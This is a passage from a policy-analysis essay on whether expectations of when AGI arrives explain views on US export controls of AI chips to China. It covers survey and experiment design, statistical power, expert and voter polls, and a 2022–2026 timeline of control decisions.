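*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides better evidence that timelines vary by community. Field asked 111 AI experts whether AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 1.86 and academics 3.18. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Field also didn't ask about chips. But if safety researchers spend their time among people who favour controls, they could easily absorb both shorter timelines and support for controls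 without deriving one from the other.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. But they also report that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and use the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Communities are also divided on chips. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement, from which much of the AI safety field grew, argues that electricity prices will matter at least as much as where companies make and ship chips.

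These internal disagreements make it possible to test the two explanations. If people get both beliefs from their community, members with the shortest timelines should not support controls more strongly than other members do. Newcomers should adopt both beliefs at about the same time, and a member who changes their forecast but keeps the same colleagues should still favor the same policy. The timeline explanation implies the opposite in each case.

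### Choosing the forecast to suit the policy

People's views on policy can also influence their forecasts. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Campbell and Kay tested whether people doubt a problem because they dislike its remedy. Campbell told Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." In one experiment, they described either a free-market response to climate change or government regulation. According to the sceptics' website The NESS, 55 percent of Republicans agreed with the climate science when the remedy was free-market and 22 percent when it was regulation, although the evidence about the climate was the same. In another experiment, about crime and gun control, they found a similar effect among liberals.

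In the chip dispute, people can sincerely come to believe the AI timeline that suits their policy. An official who wants to sell to China can avoid an uncomfortable choice by deciding that AGI is far away, and a supporter of controls can strengthen her case by deciding that it is near.

People can also stress a forecast without believing it more strongly. Woodhouse finds David Sacks similarly selective about the close race with China, but that doesn't show Sacks's beliefs changed.

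Politicians may be especially prone to this. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, ran experiments on 954 Danish politicians and expected that more evidence would help them set aside their prior attitudes. Instead, it made them rely on those attitudes more, according to PoliSciData's summary. Ordinary voters responded in largely the same way, according to Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics*. But when Christensen and Moynihan tried to reduce the bias by making people justify their answers, it helped voters more than politicians. They suspect that politicians learn on the job to stick to their positions.

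The comparison with climate change is limited because American parties had been fighting over environmental regulation for decades when Campbell and Kay ran their experiments, while few people had any opinion about exporting AI chips before 2022. Someone with no view on chip exports could not have chosen a forecast to defend that view. Reverse influence is more plausible among people who took a side on chips before they had to think about AGI, which probably describes many members of Congress.

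If people's policy preferences influence their AI timelines, the effect should be stronger among politicians than among engineers. Changing the proposed policy should also change people's forecasts, which wouldn't follow if timelines determined policy views. A researcher could test this by telling half of a sample that an early AGI would require a ban on chip sales and the other half that it would require more sales, then asking everyone when they expect AGI. If opponents of a ban give later dates in the first half than in the second, their policy preference is influencing their forecast.

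### An invented survey of 200 people

A hypothetical survey covers two groups of 100 people. Group A might be people who work on national security and AI safety, and group B might be people in the chip trade. The table shows how many in each group support controls.

| | Short timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Group B | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
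| Everyone | 78 of 100 (78%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Among all 200 people, those with short timelines are nearly twice as likely to support controls, a gap of 36 percentage points and a correlation of 0.37. Within each group, however, timelines make no difference to support. The gap appears only because most people with short timelines are in the group that favors controls for other reasons.

A larger sample would not help. With 20,000 people in the same proportions, the gap would still be 36 points, and the researcher would only be more confident of it. She has to compare people within each group, so she needs to know which groups matter before she writes the questions.

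Even then, she could make the opposite mistake. Suppose people join group A because they expect AI soon, and then learn from their new colleagues to support controls. The table would look the same, but timelines would now cause support by influencing which group people join, and comparing people within groups would hide that effect. To tell these cases apart, she needs to know whether people formed their timelines before or after they joined their group.

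### Coding public statements

The cheapest test is to collect people's public statements and classify them. Once the researcher has fixed the list of people, one assistant should classify their AI forecasts and another their policy positions. Otherwise, someone who has just read a call for a chip ban may interpret a vague remark about AI as a short timeline. This method covers people who would never answer a survey, such as presidents and chief executives. Because statements have dates, it can also show whether a company changed its position after its business changed.

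People don't always say in public what they think. Cerny and Truex asked half of their respondents to enter their names before answering, and let the other half stay anonymous. This made little difference in the whole sample. But about a fifth of respondents said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure over their views on China. Among them, those who gave their names were more hawkish on several questions, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale. That comparison was exploratory, but some interviewees also framed their advice in terms of threats to make it more persuasive.

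If people feel pressure to support controls whatever their timelines, the public record will overstate support for controls and understate the link between timelines and private views. If people feel pressure to sound alarmed about both AI and China, the record will overstate that link. Public statements can't show which is happening, or whether speakers believe the forecasts they choose to mention.

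### Measuring the rivals in a survey

An anonymous survey can ask everyone about both AI timelines and export controls. Its forecasting questions need clear definitions as well as several dates. In one survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey also has to ask when people expect AGI. Field asked when it *should* be built, and someone who wants it in 2060 may well expect it in 2028.

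Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1997), in *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?*, offer a good model for the rest. They asked economists at 40 leading American universities what they thought of policies such as a higher minimum wage. They also asked for estimates of the relevant facts, such as how many teenagers the increase would put out of work, and about the economists' values and political party. They could then estimate how much each of these helps predict policy views once the others are known.

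Economists' policy views correlated much more strongly with their values than with their factual estimates. The typical correlation between a policy question and a values question was 0.53 among labour economists and 0.35 among specialists in taxation and public spending. If experts on chips resemble economists, their attitudes to China will predict their views on export controls better than their AI timelines do.

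Fuchs and colleagues admit that answers to their values questions could also count as general policy preferences. An economist who says she favours redistribution has already partly answered a question about welfare payments. Similarly, asking whether the United States should contain China comes close to asking about chip controls, so including that question would make the general attitude look more important than it is. Questions about Taiwan or Chinese students avoid this problem, but they measure the attitude less accurately.

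Inaccurate measurement is a serious problem too. If the questions in the invented survey put one person in five into the wrong group, whatever their timeline, support among those labelled A would be about 86 percent with short timelines and 60 percent with long ones. Among those labelled B, it would be 60 and 34 percent. Even though the researcher had correctly compared people within groups, she would still find a gap of about 26 points that timelines did not cause. She needs several questions about each rival explanation, including where people have worked, whose research they read, who funds them and whether they own shares in AI or chip companies.

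The order of the questions could also matter, because someone who has just forecast AGI for 2028 may feel that she ought to support controls. Fuchs and colleagues reversed the order for half of the labour economists, which significantly changed the average answer to only one question. The check is worth repeating for chip controls, a newer subject on which people may have less settled views.

### How many people a survey needs

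A small survey can miss a real relationship by chance. Researchers usually want 80 percent *power*, meaning that if the relationship exists, four out of five such surveys would detect it. They also usually accept a 5 percent risk of finding a relationship where none exists. With these standards, the smallest correlation that *n* people can reliably detect is approximately

*r* = tanh(2.8 / √(*n* − 3)),

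where tanh is a function that hardly changes small numbers. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5 percent risk, and 0.84, which comes from the 80 percent power.

Field's survey had 111 people, enough to reliably detect a correlation of about 0.26 or larger. If half of them had short timelines and half supported controls, a correlation of 0.26 would mean 63 percent support among people with short timelines and 37 percent among people with long ones. A survey of this size would often miss a smaller gap. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 takes nearly 200 people, and detecting 0.1 takes almost 800.

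Vague questions raise these numbers further because they add noise to the answers. Suppose the true correlation is 0.4, but 40 percent of the variation in the answers to each question is random. The survey will show a correlation of about 0.24, and 111 people are too few to detect that reliably.

Comparing people within groups also requires a larger sample than comparing everyone, because it depends on the few people whose timelines are unusual for their group. In the invented survey, these are the 20 people in group A with long timelines and the 20 in group B with short ones. The gap within each group is zero, but the margin of error on the combined result is about plus or minus 12 points. A researcher could conclude that the effect of timelines is much smaller than the overall 36-point gap, but not that it is zero.

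### Asking about other dates

A survey can also ask people what US policy on chip sales they would favour under different timelines, such as AGI arriving in 2028 and AGI arriving in 2045. Each person's employer, colleagues and attitude to China stay the same between the two questions, so none of these can explain a change in their answer.

Some people already make their views on export controls explicitly conditional on AI timelines. For example, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* based its case for looser controls on the claim that AI progress had levelled off. Progress since then has been fast, so an author who meant the condition seriously should now be less confident that controls should be looser.

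The answers put a rough limit on how much timelines could explain. Suppose only 10 percent of the people in the invented survey would answer differently under a 2028 forecast than under a 2045 one. If people predict their own answers correctly, changing everyone's forecast could move total support by at most 10 points, so most of the 36-point gap must have another cause.

But people may not know what they would think in each case. Someone who sees both questions side by side may also guess that the researcher expects different answers and supply them. One solution is to ask half the sample only about 2028 and the other half only about 2045, although this shows only the average difference, not which people would change their answer. The researcher should also tell respondents how good to assume China's chips will be in that year, so that their answers don't depend on their own forecasts of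 Chinese chipmaking.

A sensible answer to a hypothetical question also doesn't show what a person would do in practice. An Nvidia lobbyist might agree that AGI arriving in 2028 would justify an export ban, later become convinced that it will arrive then, and still lobby against the ban.

### Assigning forecasts at random

An experiment can try to change people's forecasts directly. The researcher randomly assigns half of the sample to read a well-argued case for AGI within a few years, and the other half to read an equally good case that it will take decades. Both texts can present real expert forecasts, so no deception is needed. Random assignment will give the two halves similar numbers of hawks, chip sellers and safety researchers, so a difference between the halves in support for controls must come from the texts.

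A change in readers' views on export controls need not come from the timelines in the texts. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay argues that AGI is near, but it also warns about China, so a reader could finish it with the same timeline as before and a greater fear of China. The texts should leave out China and national security, and the researcher should ask afterwards whether readers' views on those subjects changed.

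The texts also have to change people's forecasts, because otherwise we can't tell from an unchanged policy view whether forecasts affect it. Field gave people one of four readings, including an excerpt from Aschenbrenner, and found that their beliefs hardly changed.

Even a successful text will probably persuade only some readers. Suppose it moves one person in four from a long timeline to a short one, and that this change raises their support for controls by 40 points. Support in the whole sample would rise by only 10 points. The researcher would need nearly 800 people to detect this reliably. With 200, she could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

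Researchers can run experiments on policymakers. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes one with 232 elected local policymakers in the United States, enough to detect a difference of about 18 points between two equal groups. The 954 Danish politicians would have been enough to detect a difference of about 9 points. Far fewer national officials decide on chip exports, so a study of them would have to use other methods or be limited to detecting very large effects.

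### Following the same people

An experiment of this kind lasts minutes, while people may take months to work out what a new forecast means for policy. A panel study, which asks the same people the same questions every few months for several years, can show whether people whose timelines shorten later become more supportive of controls. If their views on controls usually change first, it is more likely that those views influence their timelines. If both change soon after a person takes a new job, commercial interest or community is the more likely explanation.

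News can change everyone's views at once, so researchers using a panel survey have to compare people who lived through the same events. Suppose Chinese companies release several impressive models in a year when 50 respondents' timelines become much shorter and their support for controls rises from 50 to 60 percent. If support among the other respondents rises from 50 to 58 percent that year, the shorter timelines can account for only about 2 points of the 10-point rise.

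Researchers don't randomly assign the changes they observe in a panel, so something unmeasured could still cause them. For example, a person who spends a year reading about AI may learn about both faster progress and Chinese military projects. The best design would combine the two methods by giving new forecasts to a random subset of a panel and interviewing everyone again months later.

### Results that would count against the claim

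A good survey that found almost no relationship between timelines and policy views would cast serious doubt on the descriptive version of the claim. Even 111 respondents could be enough. If their answers showed a correlation of exactly zero, the margin of error would be about 0.19 in either direction, and a correlation of 0.19 would mean that timelines account for less than 4 percent of the variation in policy views. Such a survey couldn't rule out a weak relationship, but it could refute the idea that the dispute comes down to timelines.

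The researcher should first compare support for new controls among people with short, medium and long AI timelines. Support could peak in the middle group, and a simple correlation would miss that relationship.

The strongest evidence against the claim that timelines shape views on export controls would be an experiment or panel in which people's forecasts changed a lot but their policy views didn't. An average change of zero would not be quite enough, because people could react to the same forecast in opposite ways and cancel each other out. Asking each person which policy they would favor if advanced AI arrived in 2028, and which if it arrived in 2045, would reveal those opposite reactions. If hardly anyone's answer changed in either direction, the causal claim would be very hard to defend.

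A small effect would also count against the strong claim. Suppose expecting AGI in 2028 rather than 2045 raised support for export controls by 5 points, while going from the friendliest attitude toward China to the most hostile raised it by 50. Timelines would then affect people's views, but the dispute would mostly be about China.

The normative version would survive all of these results, because it is about how people ought to reason.

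## What surveys and experiments have found

No published survey appears to have asked the same people both when they expect transformative AI and whether they want to limit chip sales to China, so the correlation between the two is unknown. But researchers have asked national security practitioners when they expect AGI, polled voters on chip controls, and tested whether reading a forecast changes people's views on other policies.

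Regular forecasting panels don't provide the missing evidence, because their questions are mostly about what governments will do rather than what they should do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, one such panel has forecast when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Someone who expects such a restriction in 2027 may still strongly oppose it.

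### National security practitioners who expect AGI soon

The most relevant forecasts come from people who have worked on security policy. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 of them between April 30 and July 15, 2026. About 87 percent had served in the US government, and roughly nine people had worked at the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls.

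*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 percent of survey respondents expected "AGI-like" systems by 2032 and 80 percent by 2035. It defines these as systems with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median forecast for the transition from these systems to superintelligence was 2038, though twenty respondents said it would never happen.

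The respondents agreed much less about what to do. When asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38 percent chose a balanced approach, 32 percent favoured safety and 29 percent favoured speed. In their written answers, some wanted the United States to concentrate on winning the competition, while others wanted to move resources into arms control even if that made American AI less capable.

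These percentages limit how closely expecting AGI early can be linked to favouring either speed or safety. Even if everyone who favoured speed expected AGI by 2035, about half of the sample must have expected it by then without favouring speed. The result is almost the same for safety. So expecting AGI within ten years does not commit a person to racing or to caution.

That doesn't refute the claim about chip controls, which are a separate question from speed and safety. A person can want American AI development to slow down and still want to keep chips from China. The Trump administration has wanted to speed up American AI and has also allowed some chip sales to China. The survey's questions about China don't measure support for controls either. Fifty-four percent of respondents thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the two countries, and 7 percent thought it would reduce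 that risk. Someone in the 54 percent could support controls to keep China weaker or oppose them for fear of provoking China.

One respondent suggested that the decisive competition might be over which countries' models other governments, armies and companies come to rely on. This is close to Jensen Huang's argument for selling chips, and someone can believe it whether they expect AGI in 2028 or 2048.

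Tkeshelashvili and colleagues reported people's AGI dates separately from their views on speed and safety, but they could compare the two for each person using the answers the institute already has. They made this kind of comparison for the 56 people who gave both their probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 and the highest probability they thought society should accept. Of those people, 61 percent put the risk at or above their own limit.

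The comparison would still have weaknesses, partly because the institute recruited people through professional networks and recommendations, which probably attracted those who already thought AI was important. The Future of Life Institute supported the project and also promoted a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. Only about 22 respondents expected AGI after 2035 or not at all, too few to show reliably how people with long timelines differ from the rest.

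The survey also shows that timelines are hard to measure, even among experts. For each event, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of it happening. But 17 people gave years in an impossible order, such as a 10 percent year later than their 50 percent year, and two more seem to have reversed all three. Together they made up about one respondent in six. For the 17, the researchers kept only the 50 percent year, so they lost the 10 percent year, which matters most for a policy designed for an early arrival.

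### Whether experts disagree about dates or effects

People who expect AI at the same time can disagree about what it will do. Economists have measured how much each kind of disagreement matters for economic growth, but not for chip controls.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent records and members of the public. Each respondent gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030 and forecast what the economy would look like in each. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

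An invented example shows why this is useful. One economist gives the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance and expects growth of 3 percent a year if it happens. Another gives it a 40 percent chance and expects 6 percent. Both expect 2 percent otherwise, so their overall forecasts are 2.2 and 3.6 percent. The first economist's forecast would rise to 2.4 percent if she adopted only the second's probability, and to 2.8 percent if she adopted only the second's view of the effects. Their disagreement about effects therefore matters more to the gap between their forecasts than their disagreement about probability.

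The real experts followed the same pattern. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, not about how fast it would arrive. This contradicts an earlier view that the pace of AI was the main source of disagreement. On average, the economists gave a 61 percent chance to the moderate or rapid scenario, so the result wasn't due to all of them dismissing rapid progress.

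If experts on chips resemble these experts, they will disagree more about the value of a lead in AI than about when transformative AI will arrive. *B* and *L* in the break-even formula would then explain more of the dispute than the AI forecast does. The comparison isn't exact, because economic growth is a poor measure of military power. Someone might expect very capable AI to add only a percentage point to growth and still think it would win a war.

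In every group surveyed, the median respondent expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but the groups wanted different policies. Among economists, 72 percent supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, and only 14 percent supported a job guarantee. The public supported both kinds of policy. People with fairly similar expectations of AI can therefore want quite different policies, at least on jobs.

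One of the most important beliefs about the effects of chip controls is whether the leading country can stay ahead. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, collected 362 responses from its members and foreign policy experts at partner institutes between April 30 and June 16, 2026. Respondents placed a slider between two descriptions of 2035, one in which only two or three actors could build the most advanced AI and one in which dozens could.

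Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* found that 46 percent of experts expected AI to stay concentrated and 54 percent expected it to spread. Only 10 percent chose a position near the middle, so the experts seem to be divided into two camps rather than all unsure.

Respondents who expect advanced AI to spread to dozens of countries and other actors have less reason to think that a lead will last, so they could expect AGI in 2028 and still doubt that chip controls would achieve much. But expectations about how widely advanced AI will spread don't always predict views on controls. If only two actors can build advanced AI in 2035, one of them could easily be China, which is the main outcome the controls are meant to prevent. Some respondents may also expect advanced AI to stay concentrated because they expect governments to keep restricting chips.

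Age accounts for part of the split. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected concentration, compared with 32 percent of those aged 65 or older. The groups had 65 and 95 people, which gives the 29-point difference a margin of error of about 15 points, so the difference is probably real. If younger experts also expect AGI sooner, age could explain a correlation between short timelines and belief in a lasting lead, even if neither causes the other. Brandt and Segal don't report asking when AGI will arrive, so their results can't show whether short timelines and belief in a lasting lead are linked in this way.

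### Economists on the next ten years

The Clark Center, at the University of Chicago, regularly asks about 40 prominent American economists whether they agree with a statement, and weights their answers by confidence. The first statement in its *Chip War* poll was that controls on advanced chip technology and equipment would do a lot to maintain American dominance of the industry over the next ten years. After weighting, 57 percent were uncertain, and more of the rest disagreed than agreed.

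They were more confident about the drawbacks. Weighted in the same way, 63 percent agreed that the controls would substantially raise China's presence in the industry over those ten years, and only 4 percent disagreed. Ivan Werning of MIT thought controls would probably help preserve American dominance in the short term, but he was much less sure that they would over ten years, because China would respond by investing. His answer closely matches the window argument, although he didn't mention AI.

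Other economists questioned parts of that argument. Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale wrote that she used to be sceptical, but her own research had convinced her that past controls had slowed China down. If China comes to dominate the industry, she thinks it will do so despite the controls. Steven Kaplan and Anil Kashyap of Chicago expected China to invest or expand its presence anyway, so they found it hard to say how much the controls added. They doubt that *L* in the formula is large. William Nordhaus of Yale found it hard to see how the United States could keep the technology from leaking for more than a few years.

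The poll is mainly relevant to the normative claim. It supports the idea that time matters, since many economists expect China's industry to grow in response to the controls. But the poll's statements were about dominance of the chip industry, and a policy could fail to preserve that dominance and still keep China short of computing power for a few critical years. The statements also combined chips with equipment. David Autor of MIT objected that the important restrictions were on chip-design software and ASML's lithography machines, not on the sale of chips. His answer is therefore weak evidence of whether he would allow H200 sales to China.

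### What voters think of chip controls

Polls of voters ask directly about chips but not about when AGI will arrive, which is the opposite problem from surveys of experts. On June 18, 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling group that favours stronger AI regulation, asked 1,023 likely voters about three bills (*Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*, 2026).

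| Bill | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act: more congressional oversight of chip exports | 66% | 63% | 72% | 61% |
| MATCH Act: allies adopt American rules on chipmaking equipment | 63% | 59% | 77% | 50% |
| Chip Security Act: exporters add checks and report diversion | 60% | 57% | 68% | 54% |

AI Policy Institute's *Export Control Toplines* (2026) found far more supporters than opponents for all three bills, but the wording helped, since voters read a short description of each bill with no argument against it. Even so, between 21 and 24 percent were unsure. The description of the AI OVERWATCH Act mentioned oversight but left out the requirement that the government refuse licences for the most powerful chips. The Chip Security Act is about catching illegal shipments, so someone who wants to sell more chips to China legally could support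 it too.

The pollsters also asked voters to choose between broad goals. Two-thirds put keeping powerful AI from "America's enemies" ahead of encouraging innovation. Nearly as many chose restricting chip sales "when needed" for national security over helping American companies sell more. Few people would object to restrictions that the question already describes as needed, and the dispute over the H200 is about whether restricting its sale is needed.

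A better test of public opinion gives voters arguments from both sides, as YouGov did in a survey of 1,000 registered voters from May 1 to 5, 2026. It ran the survey for American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants to ban all sales of advanced AI chips to China. In American Compass' AI and China Survey (2026), 58 percent of voters would ban every sale. 33 percent would sell only chips a year or two behind the best, which is roughly what the United States allowed with the H200. The remaining 9 percent would sell China the most advanced chips.

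Voters who wanted any restriction then chose the most convincing reason for it. Of those who wanted a complete ban, 44 percent chose the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian government. Only 17 percent chose the argument that the United States is in a race and should build the biggest possible lead, which comes closest to the reasoning that connects AI timelines to export controls. A similarly small share of voters who would allow sales of older chips chose the race argument.

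Many voters support controls without thinking there is an important AI race. Among Democrats, 61 percent did not say that winning the race was important, and only 12 percent would sell China the best chips. So at least 49 percent of Democrats want to withhold those chips but did not call the race important. These voters may still expect AGI soon, but they can't support withholding the chips simply because they want the United States to build it first.

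General attitudes to China explain the differences between generations quite well. In the table, net concern is the percentage of people concerned about a Chinese use of AI minus the percentage who aren't. The table leaves out the 43 respondents born before 1946.

| Generation | Would prevent Chinese investment in the US | Would ban all AI chip sales to China | Net concern about superintelligence | Net concern about military uses |
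|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby boomers | 74% | 69% | 77 | 77 |
| Generation X | 67% | 65% | 60 | 59 |
| Millennials | 47% | 45% | 40 | 32 |
| Generation Z | 32% | 39% | 36 | 36 |

Each younger generation is less supportive of a chip ban and less concerned about Chinese superintelligence. But opposition to Chinese investment, which has little to do with superintelligence, falls even more. Concern about military uses is also almost the same as concern about superintelligence in every generation. The results are therefore consistent with fear of Chinese superintelligence increasing support for a ban, but also with older voters simply distrusting China more. Comparing individuals' answers could help separate these explanations, because some young voters will be very worried about superintelligence and some older ones won't be. But that still wouldn't show whether timelines affect support, because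 people can worry about superintelligence without expecting it soon.

American Compass also sorted respondents into China hawks and doves, but these categories can't explain views on chips because the score behind them includes the chip question. Even among the hawks who gave the confrontational answer on chips, investment and China itself, 55 percent wanted President Trump to seek more economic cooperation with Beijing, and only 24 percent wanted him to separate the two economies further.

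Most voters seem to support controls despite their possible long-run drawbacks. In AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, an earlier poll of 1,053 people taken during the Biden administration, respondents read arguments for and against stopping Chinese companies from renting American cloud computing. One argument against was that a restriction would speed up China's own chipmaking. Still, 61 percent supported it, 10 percent opposed it and 30 percent didn't know. The pollsters also asked whether AI progress should go faster or slower, and 83 percent said slower. They didn't ask how fast respondents expected it to go, so the poll can't test the timeline claim.

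### What AI researchers want and what they expect

Field asked AI experts when AGI should be built, not when they expect it, and gave them four choices, from never building it to developing more powerful systems as fast as possible. Their answers were closely related to whether they thought AI could be controlled. The statement that we can always turn off AI that behaves badly averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

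Field describes two broad outlooks. Some experts see AI as a tool people can control, worry less about catastrophe and want AGI sooner. Others expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation, and want to wait. This split fits the earlier argument that fear of losing control can change what a person wants from an AI race, whatever date they expect. But it is weak evidence about chip controls. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10 percent responded, so people with strong views on AI safety may have been more likely to take part.

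Expecting AGI can also lead people to favor faster development. Tech Brew (2025) reports on a survey in which 29 percent of AI researchers supported developing AI as quickly as possible and about 40 percent did not. Those who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to want fast development. The question about inevitability didn't specify a date, so respondents certain of AGI by 2028 would have given the same answer as those certain of it by 2100.

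### Giving people a date

An experiment by Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University comes closest to testing the causal claim. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no forecast.

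Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how worried they were about losing work. They also gave their views on policies including retraining workers, limiting automation and providing a universal basic income.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about jobs or support for any of the policies. As a group, people who read one of the three forecasts were more worried than people who read none, but they didn't want different policies. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found it more believable than a forecast of imminent disruption. The result could also be chance, since comparing several groups on several questions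 will sometimes show a difference that isn't real.

This result initially seems to be strong evidence against the causal claim. If moving AI's arrival from 2060 to 2026 doesn't change what people want the government to do about their own jobs, it seems unlikely to change their views on something as remote as chip exports. Other research has also found that making a risk feel closer doesn't necessarily increase support for policies against it.

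But the forecasts barely changed people's estimates of when automation would happen, so the experiment shows little about what people would do if they came to expect an early date. It does show that announcing a date to the public has little effect.

The number of participants doesn't solve this problem. If the four groups were equal, each had 610 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points between two of them on a yes-or-no question. If a text persuaded only 10 percent of its readers to expect AI much sooner, support for a policy among those persuaded would have to rise by 80 points to produce a difference that large.

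Timing also affects jobs policies differently from chip controls. Retraining is useful if automation arrives in 2030 and probably still useful if it arrives in 2060. Critics of chip controls argue that the controls are harmful if advanced AI arrives late, because China will have built its own chip industry by then. People who change their forecast could therefore reverse their view on chip controls, but would only consider retraining more or less urgent. However, voters can easily imagine losing a job, while connecting a forecast to chip policy requires answering questions about China, Taiwan and semiconductor factories that most voters have probably never considered.

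Experts are more likely to have those beliefs, so they might react more strongly. But they might react less, because they have already heard the arguments and have public positions to defend. The 2026 date would be more believable today than it was in March 2024, when it was less than three years away and AI could do far less.

Field's experiment with AI experts is the closest there is to a test on specialists. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after a short reading, and their beliefs hardly changed. One of the four texts, a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI, didn't mention AGI but had much the same effect as Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay. The experts were slightly more concerned about catastrophic risks afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

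Some experts rejected the essay's forecasting arguments outright. One respondent objected that trends do not reveal the future, and compared the reasoning to assuming that transistors will keep shrinking forever. A better-written forecast that uses the same method won't persuade someone who objects to the method itself, though a new AI system might.

The experiment was also too small to rule out fairly large effects. Only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 for each text. Comparing the final answers of two groups that size would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. That is close to the gap Field found between safety researchers and academics on whether AGI is too far away to worry about. Asking the same people before and after reading makes smaller changes easier to detect, but to produce a clear result, a text that takes less than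 five minutes to read would still have had to shift answers by a large part of that gap.

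## Whether views moved when forecasts moved, 2022 to 2026

No survey appears to have tracked the same people's AI forecasts and views on chip policy over several years. The history of the controls is a rough substitute, because both the rules and expectations of AI changed a good deal between 2022 and 2026. If timelines drive policy views, people should have supported the controls more when they came to expect powerful AI sooner, and less when they came to expect it later.

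Government decisions are only indirect evidence of whether views changed when forecasts did. An official may change a rule because she has changed her mind, but rules also change when she loses an argument to a colleague or is replaced after an election.

| Date | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Limits on less powerful chips and on sales through more countries | Tighter |
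| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule, a licensing system for the whole world | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Restrictions on Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | End of the diffusion rule, without a replacement | Looser |
| July 2025 | Approval of H20 sales | Looser |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule, extending blacklists to subsidiaries | Tighter |
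| November 2025 | One-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule | Looser |
| December 2025 | Decision to license H200 sales | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting American compute abroad | Tighter |

Every change in the table made under President Biden tightened the controls. Under President Trump, policy changed direction three times between April and November 2025. Some people's AI timelines also changed that year, but very few people's can have lengthened and shortened in step with those changes.

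### Scaling and weapons in October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first broad controls on October 7, 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even so, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026) quotes Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, as saying that their "real cause" was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Officials had been following research on *scaling laws*, the finding that AI models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more compute and data. According to AI Frontiers, this turned a broad campaign to keep China technologically behind into an explicit attempt to constrain its AI industry.

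The bureau gave mostly military reasons for the controls. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, quote its explanation that China could use the chips to build advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to make faster military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. They add that a key factor in the timing was that much better chips would soon be available. Nvidia's H100 was just replacing the A100 at the time.

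These explanations overlap, because autonomous weapons and faster military planning both depend on AI. But Miller's account also explains why the new rule covered chips made for ordinary commercial customers, which a general fear of Chinese weapons doesn't. For decades, the United States had already banned exports of chips designed for weapons. Officials had much more reason to worry about a commercial GPU if they thought AI would keep improving with compute. That belief isn't needed to explain other parts of the rule, such as the one that blocked supplies to 28 companies that had provided high-performance computing for China's military.

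But someone can believe that more compute reliably produces better AI and still not expect transformative AI until 2060. Much of the 2022 rule concerned chipmaking equipment and the American engineers who maintain it, which suggests that officials were planning for a long contest. Equipment controls take perhaps five years to affect AI, so an official who expected decisive AI by 2025 would have had little reason to start a difficult negotiation with the Netherlands and Japan over them.

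In 2022 people argued about when to impose controls, though not about when AGI would arrive. Rasser and Wolf discussed the argument that the United States should wait because the compute needed for a model's final training run was doubling about every ten months. Within two years a leading model would need about five times as much, so China would depend more on American chips and a ban would hurt it more. They replied that nobody can forecast such things reliably, and that researchers had strong incentives to find methods that needed less compute. They also noted that the rule left Chinese companies free to rent advanced computing from data centres abroad.

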